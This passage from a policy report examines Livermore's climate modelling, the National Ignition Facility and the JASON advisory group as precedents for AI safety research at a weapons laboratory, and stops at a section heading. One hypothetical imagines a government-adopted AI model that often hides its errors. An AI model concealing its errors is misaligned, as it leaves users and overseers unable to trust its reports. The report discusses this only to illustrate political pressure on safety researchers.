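The Livermore group is the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI). Its early project, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, compared models of the atmosphere alone. Every group used the same observed sea temperatures, so errors in simulating the ocean could not affect the results. The series that followed, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), compares models in which the ocean and atmosphere affect each other. CMIP has run since the 1990s under the World Climate Research Programme, an international body, and starts a new phase about every seven years. In *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*, Harvey (2026) counts dozens of participating research groups, four of them American.

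PCMDI's main contribution was to make the results easy for outsiders to use. Its staff set common data standards, helped build software for finding files, and made the output free to all researchers. According to the department, climate scientists now expect to see the output of one another's models as a result. The department has an interest in praising its programme, but the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rely heavily on studies that use these data.

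The archive has grown quickly. Hoffman (2023) put CMIP's fifth phase at more than 5 petabytes and its sixth at more than 25, including duplicate copies. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. He expected the seventh phase to reach about 100 petabytes, and CMIP's *Climate Data Node Operations Team (CDNOT)* later forecast more than 80. In the sixth phase, according to Harvey, American groups contributed about 1 petabyte and gained access to about 15 through sharing.

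Openness also made the work hard to suppress, because no official in Washington could have removed the data from every site that held it. When Livermore's data server was out of service in October 2024, PCMDI's *LLNL ESGF-Node* (2024) directed users to other sites at Oak Ridge and in Germany, Britain and Australia.

Secrecy rules seem to have caused the programme little trouble. Simulated rainfall contains no nuclear-weapons information, and much of the data came from abroad. Livermore's climate scientists still put papers through the laboratory's release process. For example, *Hosting downscaled decision-relevant community data products in ESGF2-US*, which has several PCMDI authors, carries a Livermore release number. The number shows only that the laboratory cleared the paper, but the programme's long publication record suggests clearance was usually routine.

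### Ben Santer and the 1995 report

Ben Santer joined Livermore in 1992 and became its best-known climate scientist. He looked for human "fingerprints", patterns of change that natural causes would be unlikely to produce. A brighter sun, for example, would tend to warm the whole atmosphere, while greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. The method depends on model comparison. Scientists run many models with human influences to find the expected pattern, and run models without those influences to estimate how much the climate varies naturally. They then check whether the expected pattern appears in measurements more strongly than natural variation could explain. Satellite measurements show that the lower atmosphere has warmed and the stratosphere has cooled.

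Santer was a lead author of a key chapter in the IPCC's 1995 assessment, which concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" (University of Maine, *Benjamin Santer*, 2022). After the panel published the assessment in 1996, critics of climate science attacked him personally, accusing him of removing doubts from the chapter after other scientists had approved it. The panel's leaders answered that he had made the changes in response to reviewers, as its rules required.

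Livermore kept Santer, and he continued the same research. The Department of Energy gave him its E. O. Lawrence Award in 2002. The next year, according to Berkeley Lab, his team reported in Science that human activities had caused recent changes in the temperature and height of the lower atmosphere. This is good evidence that neither the laboratory nor the department punished him for an unwelcome finding. It is weaker evidence of how firmly managers defended him in 1996, since a laboratory can keep a scientist without defending him. Santer was also already prominent outside Livermore, having won a MacArthur Fellowship in 1998. A junior researcher with the same result might have found the controversy harder to survive.

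### The seminar invitation of 2021

Santer broke with Livermore over a seminar it invited Steven Koonin to give on May 27, 2021. Koonin, a physicist at New York University who had worked for BP and in President Obama's Energy Department, had just published *Unsettled*, a book arguing that climate science is less certain than the public believes. He accepts that people have some influence on the climate but disputes how serious the effects are.

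Three days before the seminar, Santer (2021) announced in *Climate Denialism Has No Place at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* that he would have no affiliation with the laboratory after he retired that September. He wrote that Koonin was not an authority on climate and that Santer's own group already tested whether uncertainties could overturn the finding of a large human influence. He argued that Livermore was helping to spread incorrect views by hosting the talk. He had raised his concerns with managers and did not think they had dealt with them.

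Gizmodo's *Top Climate Scientist Blasts Government Lab After Denier Invited to Speak* reported that a laboratory spokesperson responded, "Differing technical opinions are part of the scientific process." The spokesperson added that Livermore had always invited speakers who disagreed with its staff and that an invitation was not an endorsement. The laboratory stood by its climate research.

Livermore has the stronger argument on independence. It withheld none of Santer's results, and he criticised it publicly while he still worked there. A laboratory that barred speakers because its own experts objected would be a poor home for research that needs outside criticism. Santer's complaint is more persuasive about expertise. Don Wuebbles, an atmospheric scientist who used to work at Livermore, told Gizmodo that most of the laboratory's work is on nuclear weapons. He said many of its staff are strong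 physicists who don't know the details of climate science, so a misleading argument can sound reasonable to them.

*National Climate Lab Loses Trades Esteemed Scientist Ben Santer*, a post on the partisan blog Daily Kos, attributes the invitation to the head of Livermore's Center for Global Security Research. If this is right, the invitation came from the security side of the laboratory, though that doesn't show that the weapons programme wanted to discredit climate research. An AI safety team at Livermore might have a similar experience, since most of its colleagues would be technically able people from other fields, and some might invite speakers who thought the team's subject was nonsense.

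### What the administration asked for and what Congress paid

In 2025 the Trump administration began trying to end most of the Department of Energy's climate research. The table combines figures, in millions of dollars, from the department's *FY 2026 Biological and Environmental Research Budget Request*, its fiscal 2027 equivalent, *Biological and Environmental Research*, and Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026). The department funds PCMDI mainly from the modelling line but does not list the program's budget separately.

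| Budget step | Earth system modelling | All Earth and environmental research | Whole branch, including biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 109.3 | 369.2 | 870.0 |
| 2026, administration's request | 30.0 | 87.8 | 394.9 |
| 2026, enacted | 118.5 | 430.0 | 854.0 |
| 2027, administration's request | 29.0 | 89.4 | 396.0 |
| 2027, House committee's bill | not given | 370.1 | 800.0 |

Congress rejected the first request and gave modelling 8% more than the year before. The administration then asked for almost the same cut again. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports a proposed 76% cut to modelling. This understates the cut, because the reduced line would also have to cover whatever remained of atmospheric research, environmental science and data management. Together the four activities received about $264 million in fiscal 2026, so the cut is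 closer to 89%. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting Earth and environmental research by only about 14% and expressed support for the modelling. The Senate had not yet written its own bill.

The requests would change the research as well as shrink it. The remaining modelling would predict conditions from weeks to years ahead, such as the water available for power stations, to support "energy expansion". It would also serve the Genesis Mission, a programme the department began in November 2025 to join laboratory computers, data and AI models in one platform. This work could still be good science, but forecasting next summer's river levels is a different task from finding out whether people are warming the planet. The research would bend in the strict sense, though towards the department's energy mission rather than weapons.

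The American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026) listed the Department of Energy's Atmospheric Radiation Measurement facility, a network of stations that observe clouds and sunlight, among the programmes Congress had protected for fiscal 2026. Congress gave the facility $96 million that year. But in its budget document for the following year, the department described that money as paying to complete the facility's work at permanent sites in Alaska, Oklahoma and the Azores region, and to clean up afterwards. It also described the $39.5 million for atmospheric research in fiscal 2026 as closing out most of the projects. The department was arguing for closure, so these descriptions may be partly wishful. Still, they show how an agency can accept money for a programme and plan to spend it on winding the programme down.

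The branch supports scientists at many laboratories and universities. The department estimates that the 2027 request would cut their full-time positions from 3,122 to 1,505, and that permanent staff with doctorates would account for 913 of the losses. Even if Congress refuses the cut again, some of these people may leave before a third request.

### The department's own climate report

The administration also produced a competing assessment of the science. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's department had a climate programme with 36 years' experience, but he chose five outside authors, including Koonin, for a Climate Working Group. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* describes them as known for their scepticism of climate science. The group sent its report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May 2025, and the department published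 it on July 29. The EPA cited the report to support withdrawing its "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare.

Dozens of independent scientists wrote a joint rebuttal, and the American Meteorological Society found "five foundational flaws" in the report, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires government advisory groups to include balanced views and meet in public. (Santer had served on the Union of Concerned Scientists' board.) NPR (2025) confirmed that Wright had disbanded the working group in a September 3 letter.

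On January 30, 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the department had broken the law, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The plaintiffs' victory was limited. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court ordered the department to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report, but found that the government had repaired the harm of secrecy by disclosing its records. The court also dismissed the EPA from the case for lack of evidence that it had broken the same law. The judge ruled on how the department had set up the committee, not on whether the committee was right about the climate. On February 12, President Trump announced that his administration had rescinded the endangerment finding.

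### The programme in 2026

Livermore no longer runs the archive it helped to create. CMIP announced on July 29, 2025, that Livermore's server, which had held the most complete collection of data from CMIP's sixth phase, had shut down. According to an earlier notice, the server was closing because its hardware was ageing, and all the data would move to Oak Ridge and Argonne. Politics probably did not cause the move, because the department had chosen a joint team from the three laboratories to modernise the system in time for fiscal 2022. As Los Alamos had done with GenBank, Livermore gave up a public database without harming most of its users, although the American and European search systems gave different results for a time.

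It is less clear whether the department will take part in CMIP's seventh phase. In March 2026 a Livermore spokesperson told Harvey that several staff were away and he could not answer questions about it before publication. The department has usually contributed fewer simulations than the other American groups, so losing its data standards and storage would matter more than losing its simulations. Paul Durack, who left Livermore and now works for the government of Western Australia, said US leadership of the project had become "quite diminished" over the previous year.

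### Where the pressure came from

The fiscal 2027 request, as already noted, cuts the branch's money almost as deeply at Oak Ridge as at Livermore. If the weapons mission were displacing climate research, Livermore's climate work should have suffered more than similar work elsewhere. Climate research with no connection to weapons has fared at least as badly. AFP's *In Colorado, Trump cuts to climate research take toll* reports that the administration has moved to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which it called a source of "climate alarmism". Freedman (2026), in *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research*, reports that the centre is also due to lose control of a supercomputer that serves about 1,500 researchers. The department's former renewable energy laboratory, also in Colorado, dismissed 134 people in February 2026.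 Its spokesman told CPR News that one aim was "alignment with DOE priorities" (*National Lab of the Rockies, formerly NREL, lays off more than 130*, 2026).

The politics of the parent department and the White House therefore explain far more than the weapons mission or classification does. The weapons budget could still have an indirect effect. Climate modellers know how to run large simulations, and Livermore's total funding is due to rise while their own falls. Some may take weapons jobs without anyone pressing them to, and a climate programme could lose its staff that way while it still had grants.

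Supporters of the administration can reasonably answer that elected governments are entitled to choose which research to fund. That is a fair defence of a budget cut, but a poor one of secretly choosing authors to contradict a field's main findings. The court found that the law does not allow a department to assemble its advisers that way.

An AI safety team at one of these laboratories would face the same kind of pressure. If it found that a model the government had adopted across agencies often hid its errors, an administration that disliked the finding could ask Congress to end the team's funding, direct the team to topics the administration considered more useful, or appoint a friendlier panel. Civilian sponsorship would protect the team from the NNSA's priorities but not from these actions. Support in Congress would help, especially if the law specified the research as well as the amount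 of funding.

The climate programme's best protection has been that its findings never depended on Livermore alone. Dozens of groups ran the same experiments, and several countries kept the results. AI safety researchers could copy this by having institutes in several countries run a standard set of tests on the same models and put the output in a public archive. They would need companies to give them access to the models, whereas most climate groups were publicly funded and willing to share. They would also have to keep the work unclassified, because a team at Livermore could not lawfully send a classified finding to an archive in Germany.

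## The National Ignition Facility: weapons research and fusion energy, 1993 to 2026

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore is the most energetic laser in the world. The NNSA pays for it as part of stockpile stewardship, but Livermore has long also presented it to the public as a step towards fusion power. University scientists use it for a small part of each year to study stars and planets. Outside AI researchers working on one of Livermore's large computers would be in a similar position, because they too would be using a machine that a weapons programme owns and needs.

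### How the laser produces fusion

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The NIF's fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which fuse into helium. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot and dense for many of them to fuse.

GAO's *Improvements Needed for Managing Recapitalization of Fusion Facilities* (2025) describes the method. A small capsule containing frozen fuel sits inside a gold can. The laser's 192 beams heat the can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer shell, and the recoil drives the fuel inwards, much as exhaust pushes a rocket forwards. Fusion starts at the hot centre and produces helium nuclei, which heat the surrounding fuel, so the burn can spread before the capsule flies apart.

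Most of a nuclear weapon's energy comes from matter in this hot, dense state, which scientists once studied through explosive tests. They now squeeze plutonium with the laser and measure its response to check their simulations. A successful fusion shot also releases an intense burst of neutrons, which they can use to test whether warhead parts would survive a nearby nuclear explosion.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that it exposed small samples of weapons-grade plutonium to such a burst on October 1, 2025. Some samples came from an old warhead and others from a newly made part for the W87-1 warhead. The facility's director, Brunton (2026), reports in *National Ignition Facility Update* that a fusion shot has helped certify that the W87-1 would survive an attack.

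### Approval, overruns and a missed deadline

The Department of Energy approved the project in stages from 1993, just after explosive testing stopped. Secrecy was an obstacle to the project's energy goals. In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from a fission explosion compress the fusion fuel, an idea central to the Progressive case in 1979. The gold can uses the same principle on a tiny scale, so the government had classified much of the research.

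In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary declassified most research on inertial confinement fusion. Physicists without security clearances could now discuss how the fuel capsules worked, and Livermore could publish far more of its results. Weapon designs remained secret. The Atomic Energy Act had not changed, but its secrecy rules no longer covered a large body of physics. Without this declassification, the NIF probably could not have served many university users.

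Construction of the NIF began in 1997, and the laser started operating in 2009, years late and at roughly three times the original cost estimate of a little over $1 billion. In 1993 Congress had cancelled a civilian project, a huge particle accelerator in Texas called the Superconducting Super Collider, after its costs grew. The NIF's weapons purpose probably helped it avoid cancellation, because the NNSA had few other ways to study matter under the conditions the laser creates.

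The facility's managers had promised to achieve ignition, meaning that fusion would release more energy than the laser delivered, by the end of September 2012, but they missed the deadline. The fuel reached only about half the pressure that the predictions required, and the NNSA had to explain the failure to Congress. For fiscal 2013, the NNSA planned to give 40% of shots to ignition, 50% to weapons physics and 10% to basic science. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory counted 72 ignition shots and 86 for weapons physics and related science that year, close to the planned ratio. It still described laser fusion as a possible "carbon-free energy source."

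Livermore had meanwhile been designing a power plant called LIFE, short for Laser Inertial Fusion Energy, which would have fired many times a second and used the heat from each shot to drive turbines. At ten shots a second, it would have needed 864,000 capsules a day, whereas the NIF averaged 337 shots a year between fiscal 2020 and 2024. The plan depended on the NIF reaching ignition roughly on time, and Livermore dropped it within about two years of the missed deadline. The NIF kept running because weapons scientists could use it without ignition. LIFE lost its backing after a setback that the weapons programme could withstand, but it was not redirected towards weapons work.

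### The energy account of December 5, 2022

The NIF achieved ignition on December 5, 2022, ten years after the deadline. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules of light to the target, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, called the "target gain," was 1.54.

The machine drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light. The fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules, or about 1% as much. The electricity figure is uncertain. GAO says the laser needs about a hundred times the energy it delivers, which would be 205 megajoules for this shot and would raise the result to 1.5%. By GAO's figure for household energy use, the fusion energy would have run an average American home for about 45 minutes, while 300 megajoules would have run it for nearly three days.

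The highest yield so far is 8.6 megajoules, from a shot on April 7, 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory puts the laser energy at 2.08 megajoules and the target gain at 4.13, while Brunton's slides give 2.05 megajoules and 4.2. If the shot used the same 300 megajoules of electricity, the reaction released just under 3% of that energy.

The improvement came partly from a small change to the capsule. Its carbon shell contains some tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. Earlier capsules had a tungsten layer with sharp edges. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that these edges could set off instabilities that mixed shell material into the fuel. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. Two experiments with this design produced up to 2.2 times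 as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design.

A power plant would still need a much higher gain. Suppose its laser turned 10% of its electricity into light, far better than the NIF's does, and its turbines turned 40% of the fusion heat into electricity. Each unit of light would then require ten units of electricity, so the fuel would have to release 25 units of heat just to power the next shot. Even that gain, about six times the record, would leave the plant no electricity to sell.

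Both ways of measuring gain are legitimate. Weapons scientists need target gain because it shows whether the capsule works. They want the neutrons and the extreme conditions, and can accept the high electricity use. The 1% figure matters to anyone hoping to sell power, although it is a little unfair to laser fusion because the NIF was not designed to use electricity efficiently.

The Energy Department announced the 2022 result on December 13 as an advance for both national defence and clean power. Since then, the emphasis has depended on the audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) advertised a talk by Livermore's director, Kim Budil, with the question "What if the energy that powers the stars could also power your home?" Evangelista's *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (2026) reports that the laser's acting user office director,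 speaking at a meeting for its users, called research of this kind "a cornerstone of our national security mission and the nuclear deterrent." A physics news article, AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), describes the 2022 shot as "generating more energy than was input." The article's next sentence makes clear that the input counted is the laser light, but a reader who missed that sentence might think the NIF had produced net power.

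### Who gets the shots

How the NIF divides its shots is better evidence of its purpose than any announcement. The shares below are calculated from the full breakdown for fiscal 2016 in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*.

| Purpose | Shots, fiscal 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related physics | 165 | 40% |
| Fusion ignition | 146 | 35% |
| Other national security uses | 33 | 8% |
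| Basic science ("Discovery Science") | 38 | 9% |
| New experimental capabilities | 35 | 8% |
| Total | 417 | 100% |

The table has no separate row for energy. The closest is ignition, which any laser power plant would need, but Livermore explained that it wanted ignition to develop experiments for stockpile stewardship. If the ignition shots count as security work, 82% of the year's shots served the weapons programme or related missions. The NNSA's announcement, *National Ignition Facility tops 400 shots fiscal year 2016* (2016), gives the laser's chief mission as supplying data for stockpile stewardship and lists "energy security" among its additional uses.

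Basic science has done better than energy because it has reserved time and its own selection process. Scientists from any country can apply, whether they work at a university, a company or a national laboratory. In its 2020 call for proposals, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked applicants for a letter of up to three pages, then invited full proposals from some of them. A technical committee reviewed these, and the applicants with the best proposals gave oral presentations. The laboratory expected to award 15 days in total, and earlier winners had received between one and three days each.

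Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NIF Discovery Science* (2024) lists the selection criteria for experiments as scientific merit, the quality of the plan, the quality of the team and whether the work needs the NIF. The criteria do not include whether an experiment will help the weapons programme. Under the 2020 call, proposals relevant to ignition were eligible but were to be judged only as fundamental science.

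In the 2015 competition, 34 teams sent abstracts, 22 wrote full proposals and eight won a total of 18 days, according to *Opportunities on NIF as a User Facility*, slides by the facility's then director (Herrmann, 2015). Four of the ten reviewers, including the chair, worked at Livermore or Los Alamos. The others came from universities and civilian laboratories, so the weapons laboratories had strong influence on the panel but not a majority.

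Proposals also have to pass a national security review. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's early *Call For Facility Time Proposals* required the NIF's director to screen every letter of intent for nonproliferation and export control concerns. This lets the laboratory reject a sensitive experiment before it is done, which is better for the scientists than having a finished paper blocked. However, outsiders can't tell which questions the laboratory has excluded.

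Secrecy is much tighter on the weapons side. For the plutonium test of October 2025, Livermore published the date, the fusion yield and the source of the samples, but not how the neutrons affected the plutonium. It says the data will help assess whether weapons such as the W87-1 can survive an attack. Much of that assessment would be Restricted Data or otherwise classified, so a physicist without a clearance can read about the laser in detail but learn little about the experiments that matter most to its sponsor.

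Fabrizio Consoli, an Italian physicist who helped lead a recent experiment at the NIF, told MeteoWeb (*Raggi gamma ed elettroni da laser*, 2026) that each shot costs about $1 million and that access normally goes to American groups. At that price, 38 basic-science shots would cost about $38 million. Teams led from Oxford, Osaka and a French government laboratory were already using the NIF by 2015, so his remark about access is too strong. Universities lead six of the eight basic-science projects on Brunton's list for 2026, which include studies of white dwarf stars and of the matter that swirls around black holes.

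### When time runs short

Outside scientists got many more shots as the NIF became more productive. The laser fired 191 shots in fiscal 2014 and 356 in fiscal 2015 with no increase in funding. Herrmann reports 44 basic-science shots in 2015, compared with 26 in the previous five years combined. In fiscal 2023, however, the facility completed only 311 of its 380 planned shots because old equipment kept breaking down. GAO reports that the NNSA had historically put experiments ahead of maintenance.

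Higher yields have also meant longer waits after shots, because they leave more radiation in the target area and staff have to stay out for longer. *What's New for Users at the NIF* (Fournier, 2024) set out a schedule for fiscal 2025 under which a shot matching the record yield, roughly three billion billion neutrons, would add 35 hours, compared with 18 under the previous schedule. The facility now has about 120 hours a week for shots, so the wait after one such experiment would take up more than a quarter of that time.

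These problems affect both civilian users and the weapons programme that sponsors the facility. Livermore has temporarily lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules to protect its damaged optics, so the weapons programme has lost capability too. Brunton blames late maintenance funding for the damage.

But outside scientists are more exposed. The 2020 call warned that a significant cut to Livermore's fusion programme could reduce their time. When the pandemic delayed experiments, the laboratory honoured the days it had already awarded, which left fewer for new applicants. Outside scientists were also constrained by the supply of targets. Every experiment needs one, often tiny and intricate, and the effort spent on making targets for basic science rose by 50% between fiscal 2022 and 2024. Fournier told users that this was "not sustainable" and that they should reuse existing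 designs where possible. *What's New for Users at the NIF* (Fratanduono, 2026) told users that the facility would not act on some of their requests, including one for better data on crystal defects, partly because it lacked resources.

A scientist can therefore be awarded three days on the laser and still have to change her research question because nobody can make the target she needs. In that case the support budget has limited which questions she can study, although no official has redirected her research and the result is still basic science.

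### Private money for fusion energy

The 2022 result revived the case for fusion energy, and this time much of the money is private. Inertia Enterprises (2026), which wants to build a laser fusion power plant, raised $450 million and in April 2026 announced a partnership with Livermore. The company will pay for work on capsules, lasers and cheaper ways to make parts, and it gets licences to nearly 200 of the laboratory's patents, some of them exclusive. Livermore's staff will help design the company's targets with the computer codes used for the ignition shots.

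The partnership uses a type of cooperative agreement that became common at the weapons laboratories in the 1990s, then declined when Congress withdrew its subsidy. Inertia has its own reason to pay, so the partnership may last longer than most of those did. The work concentrates on what a power plant needs and a weapons programme doesn't, especially large numbers of cheap targets. In 2025 Livermore set up an institute for fusion technology to work with companies and universities.

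Privately funded fusion research can still become tied to the weapons programme. In August 2026 the NNSA signed a memorandum of understanding with Pacific Fusion, another private company, as the company broke ground on a research and manufacturing campus in Albuquerque (NNSA 2026). Pacific Fusion plans to produce high fusion yields, and the NNSA wants yields above 200 megajoules to study weapons physics that no existing machine can reach. The memorandum doesn't show that Pacific Fusion will do weapons work, but if its machine succeeds, the NNSA will probably want to use it.

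### Was the energy claim a cover?

Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore* argues that Livermore often promotes the NIF for its energy potential although its primary mission is weapons science. Some critics go further and call the energy claim a cover for weapons work. The shot figures and the plans for the laser's next upgrade support the milder criticism. The upgrade would raise the laser's energy to 2.6 megajoules and its fusion yield above 30 megajoules from 2032, and the NNSA expects it to cost between $470 million and $1 billion. Higher yields would help energy researchers understand fusion fuel, but the added amplifiers would not make the laser fire many times a second or turn electricity into light efficiently.

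The NNSA has said openly for years that the NIF exists mainly for stockpile stewardship, so calling fusion energy a "cover" for weapons research is too strong. A fairer complaint is that Livermore tells the public about power stations but leaves the NIF's electricity use and plutonium work to more detailed material. This matters when Congress or the public is deciding whether the NIF is worth its cost.

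The laser's defenders reply that the weapons programme paid for physics that nobody else would have funded. Inertia's chief executive, Jeff Lawson, says decades of public investment laid a foundation that "only America's national labs could have built." Vincent Tang, who heads Livermore's laser directorate, told users in 2026 that their open science and the laboratory's security work benefit each other in a "virtuous circle." Both men have an interest in making this case, but the budget supports it. For fiscal 2027, the request for fusion experiments in Livermore's weapons account is roughly fifteen times the Office of Science's entire proposed spending at the laboratory. It is hard to imagine a civilian sponsor keeping the NIF going through the overruns and the ten years between the missed deadline and ignition.

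An energy programme with the same money might still have built a different machine. The NIF's laser heats a gold can to make X-rays, which wastes some of the laser's energy. At the Omega laser in Rochester, which the NNSA also funds, the beams strike the capsule directly, and GAO reports that little energy is lost. The NIF's designers had technical reasons for using a can, since X-rays heat a capsule more evenly, but the method also resembles a weapon more closely. The weapons programme therefore paid for physics research that energy researchers can use, but its needs helped determine which physics was studied.

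### Sharing a weapons supercomputer

Fusion energy overlapped with the weapons programme's interests far more than the study of white dwarfs did, yet energy researchers never had a regular share of the shots. They used what they could from experiments planned for stewardship, while the astrophysicists had reserved days and chose their own experiments. The NIF's history suggests that a weapons laboratory's own need for trustworthy AI might not be enough to protect AI safety research there. Without their own computing time, safety researchers could be left with the by-products of other people's work.

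Herrmann reports that basic science gets about 8% of the laser's time. If Livermore gave the five imagined interpretability researchers the same share of a computer, it could run their jobs all year on one part of the machine. That should be easier than sharing the laser, which has to stop one experiment before it starts another. But the agreement would need to fix the number of hours and specify what happens to them if the weapons budget falls. It should also include funding for engineers to adapt the team's software and manage its data. Otherwise, the researchers could have computer time they can't use, like the scientists who have laser time but no targets.

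Secrecy would make a computer harder to share than a laser. The NIF can test plutonium one week and recreate conditions inside a star the next, and outside scientists can still work there. Once a laboratory moves a computer onto a classified network, people without clearances cannot use it, even if they were promised time on it. The team would therefore need a computer that Livermore had agreed to keep unclassified for the whole project.

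## JASON and independent advice to the sponsoring agencies, 1960 to 2026

JASON is a group of academics that advises the US government on technical questions, many of them secret. Agencies pay its members to assess whether a technology works or a claim holds up, whereas university scientists who use the fusion laser at Livermore are guests of the weapons programme. The Department of Energy has long been one of JASON's main customers. AI safety research at a weapons laboratory would probably need outside reviewers too, and JASON has more than sixty years' experience of criticising the agencies that pay it.

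### How JASON works

About 20 physicists founded JASON in January 1960. Mildred Goldberger, the wife of one of them, named it after the hero of the Greek myth. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the journalist Finkbeiner (2011) describes 30 to 40 members, mostly leading academics, all with top-secret clearances. They spend six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on questions from five to ten agencies. JASON's leaders choose new members, whereas the Defense Department picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry. The government still has some indirect influence over who joins, because it decides who gets a clearance.

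JASON works out the wording of each question with the agency beforehand. The question has to be specific, and JASON has to be able to answer it with calculations and arguments from basic science. Members will assess whether an old warhead still works, but they don't advise on whether the country should keep it. They can't easily study a subject that no agency will pay for, although Congress sometimes orders an agency to commission a study.

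The MITRE Corporation, which works only for the government, manages JASON's contracts. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official's explanation of the system used until 2019. MITRE had a five-year umbrella contract with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but the contract itself paid for no research. An agency that wanted a study added a "task order", in effect a small contract for that study. This made it easy for agencies as different as the CIA and the Census Bureau to hire JASON, but it also meant that one Pentagon office could end every agency's access by dropping the umbrella contract.

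The agency that pays for a report largely controls who sees it. Finkbeiner estimated that half to three-quarters of JASON's studies were classified, and agencies have withheld unclassified ones too. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 report on estimating crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Pentagon's research agency gave a similar reason for withholding an unclassified study, "Counterspace", and added that it contained export-controlled information.

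### A rail gun and the test ban

JASON's members have a reputation for bluntness. A Pentagon office asked them about a rail gun for the army, which would use electric current to fire projectiles along metal rails. They found that it could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough for a tank would take too many miracles. The office ended the programme. Finkbeiner's sources in government said they consult JASON only when they really want the answer, for example when an official suspects that the agency's own advisory board is being polite. The rail gun case is therefore good evidence that JASON will give bad news, but weaker evidence that it can make an agency listen when it would rather not know.

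In its best-known study, in 1995, JASON concluded that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without testing them, and that even low-yield tests were unnecessary. Puzzanghera (2002), in *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers*, notes that President Clinton declared his support for a comprehensive test ban shortly after this report, which the government partly declassified. Finkbeiner goes further and credits the study with allowing the Clinton administration to sign the treaty. Clinton had already been seeking a permanent ban, so JASON probably removed a technical objection to a policy he favoured.

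Finkbeiner also credits a later JASON study with helping to stop the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new weapon that the George W. Bush administration wanted. Most of the group's other work is harder to assess because JASON doesn't formally track what agencies do with its reports.

### How long plutonium cores last

The core of a nuclear weapon, called a pit, is a sphere or shell of plutonium that conventional explosives compress to start a chain reaction. FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that if this first nuclear explosion produces too little energy, the fusion stage of a hydrogen bomb fails completely. Plutonium's radioactive decay gradually damages the metal, although it partly repairs itself. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has used up too much of the weapon's safety margin.

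A great deal of money depends on when plutonium pits need replacing. The NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina, and its working estimate of the plant's cost is $25 billion. Los Alamos is also one of the laboratories that study how pits age, so it supplies evidence for a decision that would bring it work.

JASON concluded in 2006 that plutonium pits in most weapon types would last more than 100 years, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026). Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) puts the average age of existing pits at about 43 years.

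A Senate committee later asked for a new assessment. The NNSA (2020) told senators that the request was too broad for one summer, so the agency, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed to start with a short letter report. In that letter, dated November 2019, JASON reported that current assessments showed no "impending issues" for the stockpile. It criticised the lack of priority given to research on ageing over the previous decade, and urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" because rebuilding the factories and expertise would take so long. The formal findings and recommendations went into a secret appendix containing Restricted Data. The NNSA used the letter to help justify its production plans.

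Congress ordered a full study in its fiscal 2024 spending law. In the unclassified summary of *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated March 25, JASON reported that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not call the weapons' present performance into question. The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act, and in July the NNSA sent it a copy of the two pages with all the findings blanked out, citing an exemption that covers internal advice. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) notes that the government had made the unclassified parts of both earlier studies public. The NNSA did not release the summary with its findings intact until August 7, and it still withheld the full report.

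Critics of the production plan have somewhat overstated JASON's 2026 finding. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) calls the plan an attempt to fix a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist. JASON did find gradual changes in the plutonium, and it recommended establishing production capabilities that "may be needed" later. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 2021 that because nobody could prove whether the old pits would work or fail, the country should remove the doubt by making new ones immediately. The 2026 finding weakens his case for hurrying more than his case for having a factory. It also doesn't affect the NNSA's other reason for making pits, which is that Congress has required it to be able to produce 80 a year.

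### The break with DARPA, 2002

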